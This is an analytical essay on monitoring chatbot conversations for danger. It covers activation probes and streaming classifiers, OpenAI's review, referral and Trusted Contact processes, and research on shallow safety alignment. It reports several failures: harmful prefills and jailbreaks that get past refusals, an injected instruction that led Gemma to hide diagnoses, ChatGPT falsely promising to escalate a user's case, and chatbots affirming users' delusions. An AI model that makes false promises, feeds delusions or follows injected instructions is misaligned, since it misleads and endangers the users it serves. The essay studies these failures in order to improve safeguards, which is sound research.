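The last refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow" deployment, which normally means scoring live requests without blocking any. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, and the full system would have refused about one request in 2,000. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computing if it ran on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

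Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the older design refused only 0.073% of requests in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, so most of that drop probably did not come from the redesign. The reduction in computing is much more impressive. Some of the refused requests may have deserved refusal, which would make the rate of false refusals lower than 0.05%.

Both papers deal with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few ordinary conversations come near these subjects, which helps keep refusals rare. A monitor for self-harm or domestic violence would probably have to handle many more borderline cases, so refusals may not be as rare.

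### Reading activations instead of text

A probe takes little computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. At each token, a simple probe multiplies the activations by learned weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

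Training a probe to work on unfinished answers raises a problem that Cunningham and colleagues explain with two answers that share a harmless opening. Only one of them later turns harmful. If the training data labels each exchange as a whole, ordinary training pushes the probe toward a probability of 0.5 throughout the opening, though nothing is wrong with it yet. They gave each position in the answer a weight:

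weight(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ)

Here z(t) is the probe's raw score at position t, averaged over the latest 16 tokens, and the sum covers all positions s. The constant τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. With τ set to 1, as in the experiments, a position that scores 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one that scores −4. The probe can therefore score the shared opening as harmless with almost no penalty. A confident flag in a harmless answer receives a heavy penalty, which is appropriate when one flag can stop the answer.

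In tests on weapons-related exchanges, their probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two made somewhat different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than either alone. The probe performed best with activations from every layer of the model. In *Stop Early, Spend Less*, Shu, Li and Xue (2026) used a probe on a single middle layer. It reproduced most decisions of a strong separate monitor in under a millisecond per token, and they describe it as a low-cost substitute designed for speed more than accuracy.

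Activations may also hold information that the text does not yet show. *AERIC* (2026) presents a probe for conversations in which the harm is implicit. The probe compares how the activations change with how they change when the model answers the same kind of request safely. It separated harmful from harmless cases better than the four-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream.

However, a probe lacks some of the independence that makes a separate monitor attractive. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) notes that probes inherit the biases and gaps of the model they read. If a model represents a veiled threat in one dialect much as it represents a joke, a probe may not be able to tell them apart. Operators also have to fit a new probe when they change models, and a company that rents a model over the internet usually can't access its activations.

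Kelp, the system that Li, Wu and colleagues built, follows how activations change over the course of an answer. Simpler probes look at the latest token, so they can lose track of a warning sign from two sentences earlier. Kelp keeps a running memory of the evidence and updates it at every token:

new memory = (1 − g) × old memory + g × new evidence

The gate g lies between 0 and 1, and Kelp computes it from the latest activations and the old memory. In practice each of these is a long list of numbers, but a single number shows the idea. Suppose the memory of risk is 0.2 and the new evidence is 0.9. If g is 0.1, the memory rises only to 0.27, so one odd word changes little, but if g is 0.8, it rises to 0.76. Kelp then extends the latest change in the memory slightly further, to anticipate where the answer is heading.

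Li and colleagues had labels only for whole answers, so they trained Kelp on the assumption that an unsafe answer starts harmless and becomes harmful. Kelp learns to score the first ten tokens as harmless and the last ten according to the answer's label, and training discourages the score from fluctuating or falling between those points. The assumption fits less well when an answer is harmful from the first word, as most unsafe answers in the HaloGuard 2.0 data were.

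The Kelp monitor has 20 million parameters and adds about 0.42 milliseconds per token; writing 1,024 tokens took 23.1 seconds with it and 22.7 without. When Li and colleagues attached it to Qwen3-8B and counted any flagged token as a stop, its F1 on one test set was 0.83, compared with 0.50 for a simple probe on the latest token and 0.77 for RoBERTa, a small text classifier. Judging the answer only at the last token gave 0.85, so judging it continuously lowered F1 by only 0.02. Replacing each flagged answer with a refusal reduced the share of harmful answers from 16.5% to 2.0%, and general helpfulness hardly changed.

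Kelp's accuracy depends on the model it monitors. On the same test set, its F1 ranged from 0.77 to 0.83 across five text models. Li and colleagues also trained Kelp for one model on answers written by another. For Qwen3-8B, answers from the larger Qwen3-14B worked almost as well as its own, but answers from a Llama model worked noticeably worse.

### One answer at a time

Most of these monitors decide whether a particular answer contains something harmful. SentGuard reads one request and its answer. The version of Qwen3Guard that judges finished text receives the conversation, but it is instructed to judge "ONLY THE LAST" reply. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier comes closest to an exception, because it judges each part of the answer in the context of the conversation. However, it looks for help with weapons.

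A monitor can pass a dangerous conversation if every answer looks acceptable. Suppose someone asks for low-calorie recipes, then how to turn down dinner invitations politely, and then which clothes hide weight loss. The monitor could correctly pass all three answers and still miss signs of an eating disorder. Giving it the earlier turns might not help much if it was trained only on labels for single answers.

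The definition of harm can cause the same failure within one answer. Qwen3Guard's category for suicide and self-harm covers content that advocates it, encourages it or details methods. A kind, harmless reply to someone in immediate danger contains none of these, so a monitor that follows the definition should pass it, even if the assistant never asks whether the person is safe. To catch such a case, a monitor would need examples labeled by what was happening to the user as well as by what the assistant wrote.

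## The view that people must be brought in

Someone in immediate danger may be no safer after a kind and harmless reply. However well a chatbot detects danger and responds, it can't take away a weapon or sit with someone overnight. Those who want people involved conclude that software should detect what it can and pass serious cases to someone able to act.

Whether a threat is real also depends on facts that a chat may not contain. A user who writes about hurting a colleague may own a gun or be drafting a thriller. The police can check for weapons and earlier threats, and a relative may know about the thriller. OpenAI accepts much of this. In an October 2026 announcement, which Rijo (2026) quotes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, the company credited police, families and mental health professionals with "critical authority, context and real-world reach".

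*AI Psychosis: A Mental Health Crisis for the 21st Century* (The Observer, 2026) describes a case in which the evidence stayed divided between a chatbot and the people around its user. Jim, a 51-year-old English sign-maker, became convinced in spring 2025 that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was alive. He stopped sleeping and talked erratically. His family took him to several emergency departments, which sent him home each time. The family also encouraged him to use his laptop, because nothing else kept him still. They could see his behavior but didn't know the cause, while Grok had the whole conversation and kept agreeing with him. Doctors eventually detained him, but at first they also let him keep his devices.

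A handover could have brought the two halves of the evidence together. But Jim's family and doctors saw him in person and still missed the cause, so whoever receives a handover probably needs to know what the concern is, not just that there is one.

Help can also come from another chatbot. Allan Brooks, a ChatGPT user with no history of mental illness, came to believe in May 2025 that the fate of the world depended on him. He gave up the belief after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini, Fortune (2025) reports. A second chatbot without the first one's history can apparently sometimes help when the first did not.

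### How OpenAI passes on a case

After Brooks recovered, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know what had happened. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review, and that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who analyzed more than a million words of the chats, calls these false promises in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). Someone who believed such a promise in an emergency might wait for help that nobody was sending.

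At that time OpenAI's investigations team was looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

The process that OpenAI described in April 2026 is much broader. Automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, flag accounts and conversations. Staff read the flagged text and also look for patterns in the user's earlier behavior. OpenAI says people read it because software can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing what the user meant.

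If the reviewer finds a serious violation, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI tells no one else about most bans for violence, so a ban usually doesn't hand the case to anyone who could check on the user.

Staff investigate a small number of cases more deeply, rating the risk using structured criteria and consulting mental health and behavioral experts on difficult ones. The criteria for notifying the police allow for the possibility that a dangerous user never mentions a target, a weapon or a date.

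For danger to the user, OpenAI contacts someone close to them instead. For a teenager with a linked account this is a parent, who may receive an alert once human reviewers as well as the system have detected possible acute distress, but who cannot read the conversations. (The alerts may not be dependable: Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covers a report which found that the safeguards had failed to alert parents.)

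OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets adults choose a contact themselves. The company began to roll it out on May 7. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept the invitation, and either of them can end the arrangement later. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact directly and suggests ways to start the conversation.

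A small team of specially trained people then reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or app notification. The message says that self-harm came up in a potentially worrying way, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on how to do so. It does not quote the chat.

| Action | When OpenAI takes it | Who learns of the danger outside OpenAI |
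| --- | --- | --- |
| Account ban | A reviewer finds a serious violation | Usually nobody |
| Police referral | Investigators find an imminent and credible risk to others | The police |
| Parental alert | The system and reviewers detect possible acute distress in a linked teenager | The parents |
| Trusted Contact alert | Reviewers find a serious self-harm concern in an adult who has enrolled | The person the adult chose |

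None of these handovers covers an adult who is thinking of suicide and has not enrolled. ChatGPT can show a crisis line and urge the person to call, but they have to make the call themselves. Someone with no close friends or family may have nobody to name as a contact, though they could be at particular risk. OpenAI's announcement describes social connection as one of the most important protections against suicide.

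The Observer's investigation raises a further doubt about crisis lines. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, and his colleagues found that harm often develops gradually, as a chatbot confirms a user's distorted ideas over a long conversation. There may be no moment of open crisis to trigger a helpline number, and an alert that depends on a similar moment could fail for the same reason.

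### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before taking her own life. About 25 other people were injured.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated systems, which scan for misuse, including possible support for violence, detected the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police.

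Some of OpenAI's safety staff asked the company to tell the police, but it decided against doing so, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). OpenAI said that the activity did not meet its threshold for referral (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). The company had looked for a credible and imminent plan and judged that there was none.

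Victims suing OpenAI describe the decision much more harshly, alleging in a passage quoted by Mother Jones (2026) that the company knew she was planning the attack and chose not to warn the authorities after "a contentious internal debate". No court has yet settled what the staff knew, but both sides agree that OpenAI found the account, banned it and did not report it.

The software detected the signal, but OpenAI did not refer the case to the police. A more sensitive monitor would have made no difference to the first account, because OpenAI's staff had already seen it. Better replies from ChatGPT could not have informed the police either. This is the clearest evidence for the view that detection alone is not enough, but it is also evidence against simply trusting human review, because people made the decision not to refer.

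After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. Its contents became public only in September 2026, when Mark Follman of Mother Jones reported on large parts of her chat history. Follman told Vennavally-Rao that the two accounts contained long fantasies about mass killing, discussions of firearms and explosives, and violent images she had uploaded. ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage, but she continued. On the day of the attack, she asked about the timing of past shootings.

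Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account and, if so, what the company did. OpenAI declined to answer. The remedy depends on the answer, because either detection failed or the systems flagged the account and staff had another chance to refer the case.

Nobody can know whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, though David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent it. The police would have had eight months to visit her, but they might have found no grounds to act. Without a referral, they could not consider what she had told ChatGPT.

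OpenAI already knew how to pass information to the police. After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, it identified an account believed to belong to the suspect and shared the information with investigators, according to a company statement quoted by Mother Jones. The June decision was harder because it required predicting whether a user would commit an attack, and many people who write violent fantasies presumably never act on them.

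OpenAI changed its threshold after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. By February 26, 2026, it said that recent policy changes would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). It also set up a direct channel to the Canadian police and said it had improved its detection of people who return after a ban. In April, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. Eby called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

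OpenAI says it would now report the messages it decided not to report in June 2025, so the outcome depended on where the company had set its threshold. A lower threshold would have caught this case, but that is little indication of how many harmless users would also be reported to the police.

### More than 200 referrals

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases to law enforcement, it announced on October 30. It credited these referrals with helping to disrupt violent plots.

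Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no baseline. It did not report the total for any earlier quarter, the number of users or conversations behind the referrals, or how many referrals led to an arrest. The total may be high because OpenAI lowered its threshold, because its detection improved or because more people used ChatGPT to discuss violence. Even a full record of arrests would show only how often referrals were justified. To estimate how many dangerous users OpenAI missed, one would also need to know how many users it had not referred went on to commit violence.

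OpenAI linked to two news reports as examples of referrals that had helped. One concerned cyberstalking in Florida, and the other a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13. If the custody was continuous, it began around June 20, so OpenAI must have made that referral before the third quarter started, and it isn't one of the 200. The case does show that a referral can lead to an arrest.

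OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT automatically end a conversation if the user is fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that the company may temporarily pause an account after several such endings. When recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will share less information that someone could misuse. OpenAI said it would begin rolling out these safeguards within weeks.

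Ending a chat stops ChatGPT from helping with a plan, but it also ends any chance of calming the user in that conversation. The user may move to another service, where OpenAI cannot see what they write. Unless a reviewer reads the case, nobody learns about the danger. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violence. It was still developing an equivalent alert for paused accounts when Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) appeared.

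OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months after that. The report will include anonymized examples and what the company calls relevant data. OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of bans, chat endings or referrals by country, so the first edition may not provide the missing baseline.

### Strangers reading private conversations

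Under human review, a stranger may read what someone wrote believing that only a machine would see it. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, used leaked documents and real prompts to show that people already read ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of these conversations contain sensitive personal information. That reading serves a different purpose from safety review and would continue without it, but a user who objects to one kind of reader may well object to the other.

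Courts may also obtain the chats, even if the reviewer is careful. Smith (2025), in *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT*, reports that Altman acknowledged that a lawsuit could force the company to produce a user's most sensitive conversations, and called this "very screwed up".

OpenAI responds by limiting who sees what. Its safety reviewers work in secure systems, have restricted access and must keep what they read confidential. Parents receive only the information they need to support their child, and a trusted contact sees no part of the chat. Users of Trusted Contact also consent by choosing the person in advance. Users don't agree to police referrals in the same way, so this response is weaker there. Those referrals have to be justified by the danger to someone else, as when a therapist breaks confidentiality to warn a potential victim.

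However, if an alert protects the user's privacy by saying only that self-harm came up, the trusted contact who receives it may not know what to ask or how urgently to act. Jim's family, for example, might have needed to know that he thought his chatbot was alive.

Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions the idea that safety and privacy have to conflict, but grants that it is "not entirely wrong". It also warns that others have used child safety as an excuse to weaken privacy protections. Trusted Contact suggests that better design can reduce the conflict, but a person still has to read the conversation before the alert goes out.

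### When a referral is wrong

A false alarm in a streaming monitor deprives the user of an answer, but one that reaches the police can lead to someone losing their freedom. After his release, the Brazilian farmer had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies.

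The missing replies could matter because, if ChatGPT suggested a violent story and the user went along with it, his messages might look much worse by themselves. Rijo's account does not establish whether this happened, and the accusation may be true, so the case has not been shown to be a success or a mistake. It does show that a lot can happen to someone before a court decides.

Supporters of referral can reply that several people examine each case before it reaches the police, and that experts help with the difficult ones. The police then make their own inquiries, as they would after a call from a worried neighbor. These checks should remove many errors. But an arrest cannot be undone, unlike an account ban, which can be reversed on appeal. Violence is also rare, so even an accurate system will flag many more innocent people than dangerous ones if the threshold is low.

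Sending the police the complete exchange, including the assistant's replies, would address the lawyer's complaint. It may make the referral fairer, but it would also expose more of the user's private life.

### People who stop talking

A person who expects an alert may stop mentioning the thoughts that would trigger it. Neither software nor reviewers could then detect the danger, and the person would also lose any help the chatbot's reply might have given. It's hard to measure how often this happens, because people leave no record of what they decide not to write.

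A simple calculation shows when the loss would outweigh the benefit. Let r be the chance that a reply alone helps someone, h the chance that a reply and a handover together help, and d the share of people who would hide their distress because of the handover. If those who hide it get no help, the handover does more good overall only when:

(1 − d) × h > r

The benefit of a handover can be cancelled if the prospect of an alert makes even a modest share of people hide their distress. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reply alone helps half of the people in distress, and that the prospect of an alert makes a fifth of them hide it. The reply and handover together would then have to help more than 62.5% of those who still speak openly to help more people than the reply alone.

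Consent probably reduces the problem. People who enroll in Trusted Contact know about the alerts, choose who will receive them and get a warning before anything is sent. Some may write more openly because they want that person to know. The warning gives a user the chance to deny everything before a reviewer looks, but the reviewer could presumably still read the earlier messages.

Relying on consent does not work for people planning violence, because they have every reason to avoid attention. But monitoring can still find some people who know they may be detected. The attacker at Tumbler Ridge knew that OpenAI had banned her first account, and she kept writing about violence on her second.

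### A small team and millions of messages

Even people who judge danger well need time to read, and a correct judgment is of little use once the danger has passed or the harm has occurred. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

Human review could require a large staff. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, The Observer reports. At five minutes per user, reviewing these cases would take about 46,700 hours a week, or nearly 1,170 people working 40 hours each. OpenAI has cautioned that the estimate may change, and many of these users would not be in immediate danger. But the calculation leaves out people at risk of suicide or violence who showed no such signs.

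People who report a problem themselves may not get a prompt answer either. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, writes in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* that OpenAI left almost all of the group's reports of harmful content unanswered. This is weak evidence about the review of flagged chats, since someone may have read a report without replying, but it does not suggest that OpenAI has spare capacity.

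The practical reply is to let software sort the cases and have people review only the most serious. OpenAI already does this, and its one-hour target for Trusted Contact suggests it gives urgent cases priority. The company could also hire more reviewers. But an hour may still be too long for someone who has already decided to act, and reviews may not always meet the target.

Sorting by software also makes the reviewers depend on the software's accuracy. If it gives a dangerous conversation a low score, no reviewer sees that conversation, however many reviewers the company employs. If it flags too many harmless conversations, reviewers take longer to reach the dangerous ones. Reviewers can correct false alarms, but they can catch misses only by also reading conversations the software did not flag, which would take more staff and intrude on more people's privacy.

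## Does a model register danger while it writes, and does it act on it?

Reviewers depend on software to pick out dangerous conversations, so it matters a great deal whether the model itself uses the evidence it reads. People who favor relying on the model and people who favor a separate monitor disagree mainly about this. A model can register danger in its activations and still continue its answer unchanged, so researchers have to test registering and acting separately.

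In a small medical experiment, registering danger and acting on it did not always go together. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, 20 plainly unsafe clinical requests and 20 harmless ones. A second model translated Gemma's activations at each token into ordinary language, and a judge model looked for signs of concern or refusal in the translation.

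Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with six. As it read the requests, signs of concern appeared for 11 of the 14 it later refused, for the six it complied with, and for none of the harmless ones. The signs of concern continued while it wrote the six harmful answers. Signs of refusal mostly emerged only once Gemma began to write, when they appeared in all 14 refusals and in none of the harmful answers.

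Twenty blatant requests is a small sample, and the translating model may have added some of its own knowledge. But the translations in the six cases differed from those for the harmless requests, which suggests that Gemma registered something.

### Why safety training changes the opening most

The usual explanation for a model that continues despite such a signal is shallow alignment. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with their base models, the versions from before that training. They measured the difference at each token with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

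KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the safety-trained model's probability for a possible next token x, Q(x) is the base model's probability for the same token, and the sum covers every possible token. The divergence is zero if the two models give every token the same probability.

Suppose an answer can start with only two words, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply. If the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and the base model gives them 0.20 and 0.80, the divergence is about 1.34 (using natural logarithms). If, at some later point, the trained model gives two possible words 0.60 and 0.40 and the base model gives them 0.58 and 0.42, the divergence is less than 0.001.

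Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured how far the safety-trained model's predictions diverged from the base model's at each token of the answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Safety training had changed how the models began an answer but had done little to make them stop once a harmful answer was under way.

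Changing the opening of a model's answers is enough to make it look safe on ordinary tests. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began its answers with a short refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. In safety-trained models, the rate of harmful continuations rose from almost zero to over 50% as the researchers supplied more of a harmful answer for the models to continue.

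The training examples are part of the cause. People who write example answers have no reason to write one that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a further explanation in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. "Autoregressive consistency" is their term for a language model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. Once an answer reads "I cannot help with", even a base model will probably write "that". A model learns little from being trained on a word it would have written anyway.

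The effect can be seen in the usual training loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token. Training adjusts that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 0.1 for the first word of a refusal and 0.95 for a word near the end, the adjustments are proportional to 0.9 and 0.05, so the first word receives eighteen times as much correction.

Lyu and colleagues prove that if later tokens are nearly certain and each training step is small enough, training leaves the model's later probabilities close to where they began. The theorem covers ordinary training on example answers and DPO. However, the assumption of near-certainty is idealized. In their measurements of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but settled nearer to 0.5 than to 1. At 0.5, a token still receives half of the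 largest possible adjustment, so consistency probably explains only part of the concentration.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives more weight to a token's position. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so training corrects the model's handling of them many times, while a late token contributes only to its own prediction. The two explanations are compatible, and under either, adding more ordinary refusals to the training data would do little to teach a model to stop partway through a response.

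Consistency also suggests that harm can take hold well after the opening of an answer. Lyu and colleagues tested this with three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat and harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens. When the passage came at the start of the answer, a version further trained on ordinary refusals continued harmfully 75% to 84% of the time. A version trained to return to a refusal after a harmful opening did so 4% to 21% of the time, but this rose to 18% to 34% when the passage came partway through a refusal. In that position, a version trained on passages at varied positions continued harmfully only 3% to 6% of the time. Recovery seems to carry over only partly to positions the training did not cover, which matters for answers that turn harmful late.

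### Starting from the middle of a harmful answer

The most detailed measurements of how models behave deep into an answer come from Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They collected long harmful answers from a deliberately misaligned model and had other models continue them from different points. They counted a continuation as a refusal if a refusal phrase such as "I cannot" appeared in its first 50 tokens.

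The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B, another open Google model, with 500 harmful tokens already written. Each range covers four sets of harmful requests.

| Method | Harmful answers refused or flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Original model | 0–1.3% |
| Model trained to recover from a harmful opening | 47–61% |
| Re-inserted assistant header | 79–94% |
| Llama Guard 4 (separate classifier) | 91–95% |
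| Model asked to judge its own text | 95–99% |
| Granite Guardian (separate classifier) | 96–99.6% |
| Probe on the re-inserted header | 99.7–100% |

Gemma almost never stopped on its own, but when asked whether the same text was harmful, it nearly always said yes. So when text is openly harmful, the main weakness is that the model doesn't act on the danger it can recognize. This agrees with what Phan and colleagues found when they paused models to check themselves. However, the self-judging model also raised false alarms on 20.6% of harmless requests that contained alarming words.

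After recovery training, Gemma acted on the danger about half the time. Its training examples had placed the refusal within the first hundred tokens, and its refusal rate fell steadily as the harmful text grew longer. Just 50 steps of further training on harmless instructions largely undid the recovery training, cutting the recovery-trained model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. Commercial models were vulnerable too. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after the same number of harmful tokens.

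Zhang and colleagues restored refusals without further training by using the assistant header, a short, fixed series of tokens that the chat software places between the user's message and the model's reply. During safety training, refusals come directly after this header, so the model learns to associate it with deciding whether to refuse.

At regular intervals, the software copies the unfinished answer, adds the header to the end of the copy, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the answer and shows the refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original answer continues. With this method, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens.

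The method depends on how well the developer trained the model to refuse. It worked less well on a small DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, because the header often failed to produce a refusal. A probe on the activations at the header still detected nearly all of the harmful answers, so that model had registered the danger but often did not refuse, even with a new chance to do so at the header.

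The researchers trained these probes on activations sampled every 25 tokens from about 22,000 harmless and 11,000 harmful answers. On answers held back from training, accuracy exceeded 99.5% across several families of models. The probe raised false alarms on 0.4% of the harmless requests with alarming words. It also kept working after changes that removed the refusals. After 1,000 steps of harmless further training, it still caught more than 99% of harmful answers 100 tokens into the answer.

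The near-perfect scores may somewhat overstate how well the probe detects harm. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful answers in both the training data and the 500-token test came from a jailbroken GPT model, so the probe could have learned something about that model's writing style as well as about harm. Style is unlikely to explain the scores fully, because the probe also worked in a separate test where Gemma wrote the answers itself. Automated jailbreaks succeeded more than half the time without the probe and about 2% of the time with it. Nearly all of this text was openly harmful, though, so the results provide little evidence about whether the probe would catch an answer that drifts gradually.

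### Why the last word is a poor place to look

Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on the last token the model had written, without inserting anything, and these were consistently less accurate. As Llama-3.1-8B's answers grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to tell apart at the header but harder at the last written token.

This seems to conflict with the success of monitors that read ordinary tokens, such as the probe Anthropic tested on Claude. The difference is probably that Zhang and colleagues used a simple classifier on one token at one layer of the model, while Anthropic's probe and Kelp combine evidence from many tokens. Kelp's developers also found that a simple probe on the latest token performed much worse. Evidence of danger seems to be spread thinly over many ordinary tokens.

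Hauke and colleagues provide further evidence that ordinary tokens carry a usable signal. In a second experiment, they hid an instruction in patients' discharge letters for Gemma to leave out diagnoses and write something reassuring. A judge that read Gemma's answers detected the manipulation in 2 of 50 cases. When the same judge read the translated activations from all the tokens of those answers, it detected 49. However, in a test where a disguised instruction led Gemma to recommend a particular drug, the activations revealed the manipulation in only 7 of 50 cases, so the signal isn't always present.

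The header result also leaves some doubt about whether the model registers danger while it writes. When the software inserts the header, the model processes the whole text again at a point where it has learned to choose between helping and refusing. A strong signal there shows that the text contained evidence of danger, but the model may not have combined that evidence before then.

Zhang and colleagues examined Gemma-2's internal features as it continued one harmful answer. Features associated with refusal were almost inactive during the harmful text and became active at the re-inserted header. This is only one example, and their tool was built for the base version of the model. But the result is consistent with the medical experiment, in which signs of concern continued through the harmful answers but signs of refusal never appeared. A model may represent that a subject is dangerous without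 activating whatever normally leads it to refuse.

The header probe falls between the two rival views because it relies on the model's own processing, but software outside the model decides when to interrupt and whether to stop. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds, even in a long answer. A few harmful tokens can reach the user between checks. An operator without access to the activations can use only the version that waits for a written refusal.

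### Errors that go unnoticed

When software asks a model about its text, the question already suggests that something might be wrong. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, tested whether models notice problems without that hint. The experiment used mathematics, where a judge can locate the exact step where an answer goes wrong.

Four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters made 15,200 attempts at math problems. After each step, the model had to state its confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Theron kept only problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so the errors did not simply come from problems beyond its ability. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first mistake in each faulty solution, for a total of 2,017.

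The models' confidence hardly changed when they made an error. At the step containing the first error, their average confidence in the solution so far was between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by ten percentage points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. The 8.7% overstates how often Llama detected an error, because its confidence fell by as much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps.

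A standard measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty step receives lower confidence than a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half. A perfect detector would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5. The four models scored between 0.50 and 0.56 when the compared steps came from the same position in a solution.

Theron then replaced the models' stated confidence at the faulty step with either 95% or 10% and let them continue. The 10% figure contained no information about what was wrong, but it raised the share of correct final answers by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. When the instructions also told the models to re-examine their work if confidence fell below 50%, Phi-4, the largest of the four, reached the right answer 38.5% of the time after the 10% figure and 3.5% after the 95% figure. The models could often repair an error after a sign of doubt, though they still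 failed in most cases.

Doubt also did damage when it was misplaced. With the same instructions, a low number after a correct step reduced Llama's share of correct answers by 22.8 points. An outside monitor that injects doubt therefore has to be right often enough:

required precision = loss on sound steps / (gain on faulty steps + loss on sound steps)

Precision here means the share of the monitor's flags that mark real errors. Llama gained 15.9 points on faulty steps, so the required precision was 22.8 / (15.9 + 22.8), or about 59%. It was 28% for Qwen and 81% for Mistral. A safety monitor would need a different calculation, because failing to stop a dangerous answer and spoiling a harmless one are not equally bad.

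How far this applies to danger depends on why the models missed their errors. Theron suggests that a model may be committed to what it has just written, may be unable to recognize the error at all, or may register the error internally without lowering the number it reports. The experiment cannot distinguish between these causes because Theron did not examine activations or have the models review the same steps afresh.

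Inability to recognize harm is the least likely cause when the text is openly harmful, since Gemma judged such text correctly when asked. Blatant harm should be easier for models to detect than a mathematical error, because dangerous instructions usually look dangerous, while a wrong equation looks much like a right one until someone checks it.

The mathematics experiment may be a closer guide to danger that builds up over a conversation. To see why a note about rehoming a dog matters, a model has to connect it with a remark from twenty minutes earlier, much as it has to connect two steps of a proof, and it may never do so. In both the mathematics experiment, which injected doubt, and the Illinois experiment, an outside signal changed what the model did with text it already had. In the Illinois experiment, GPT-5 responded more carefully once it received a score for delusional talk.

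### Where reasoning models decide to refuse

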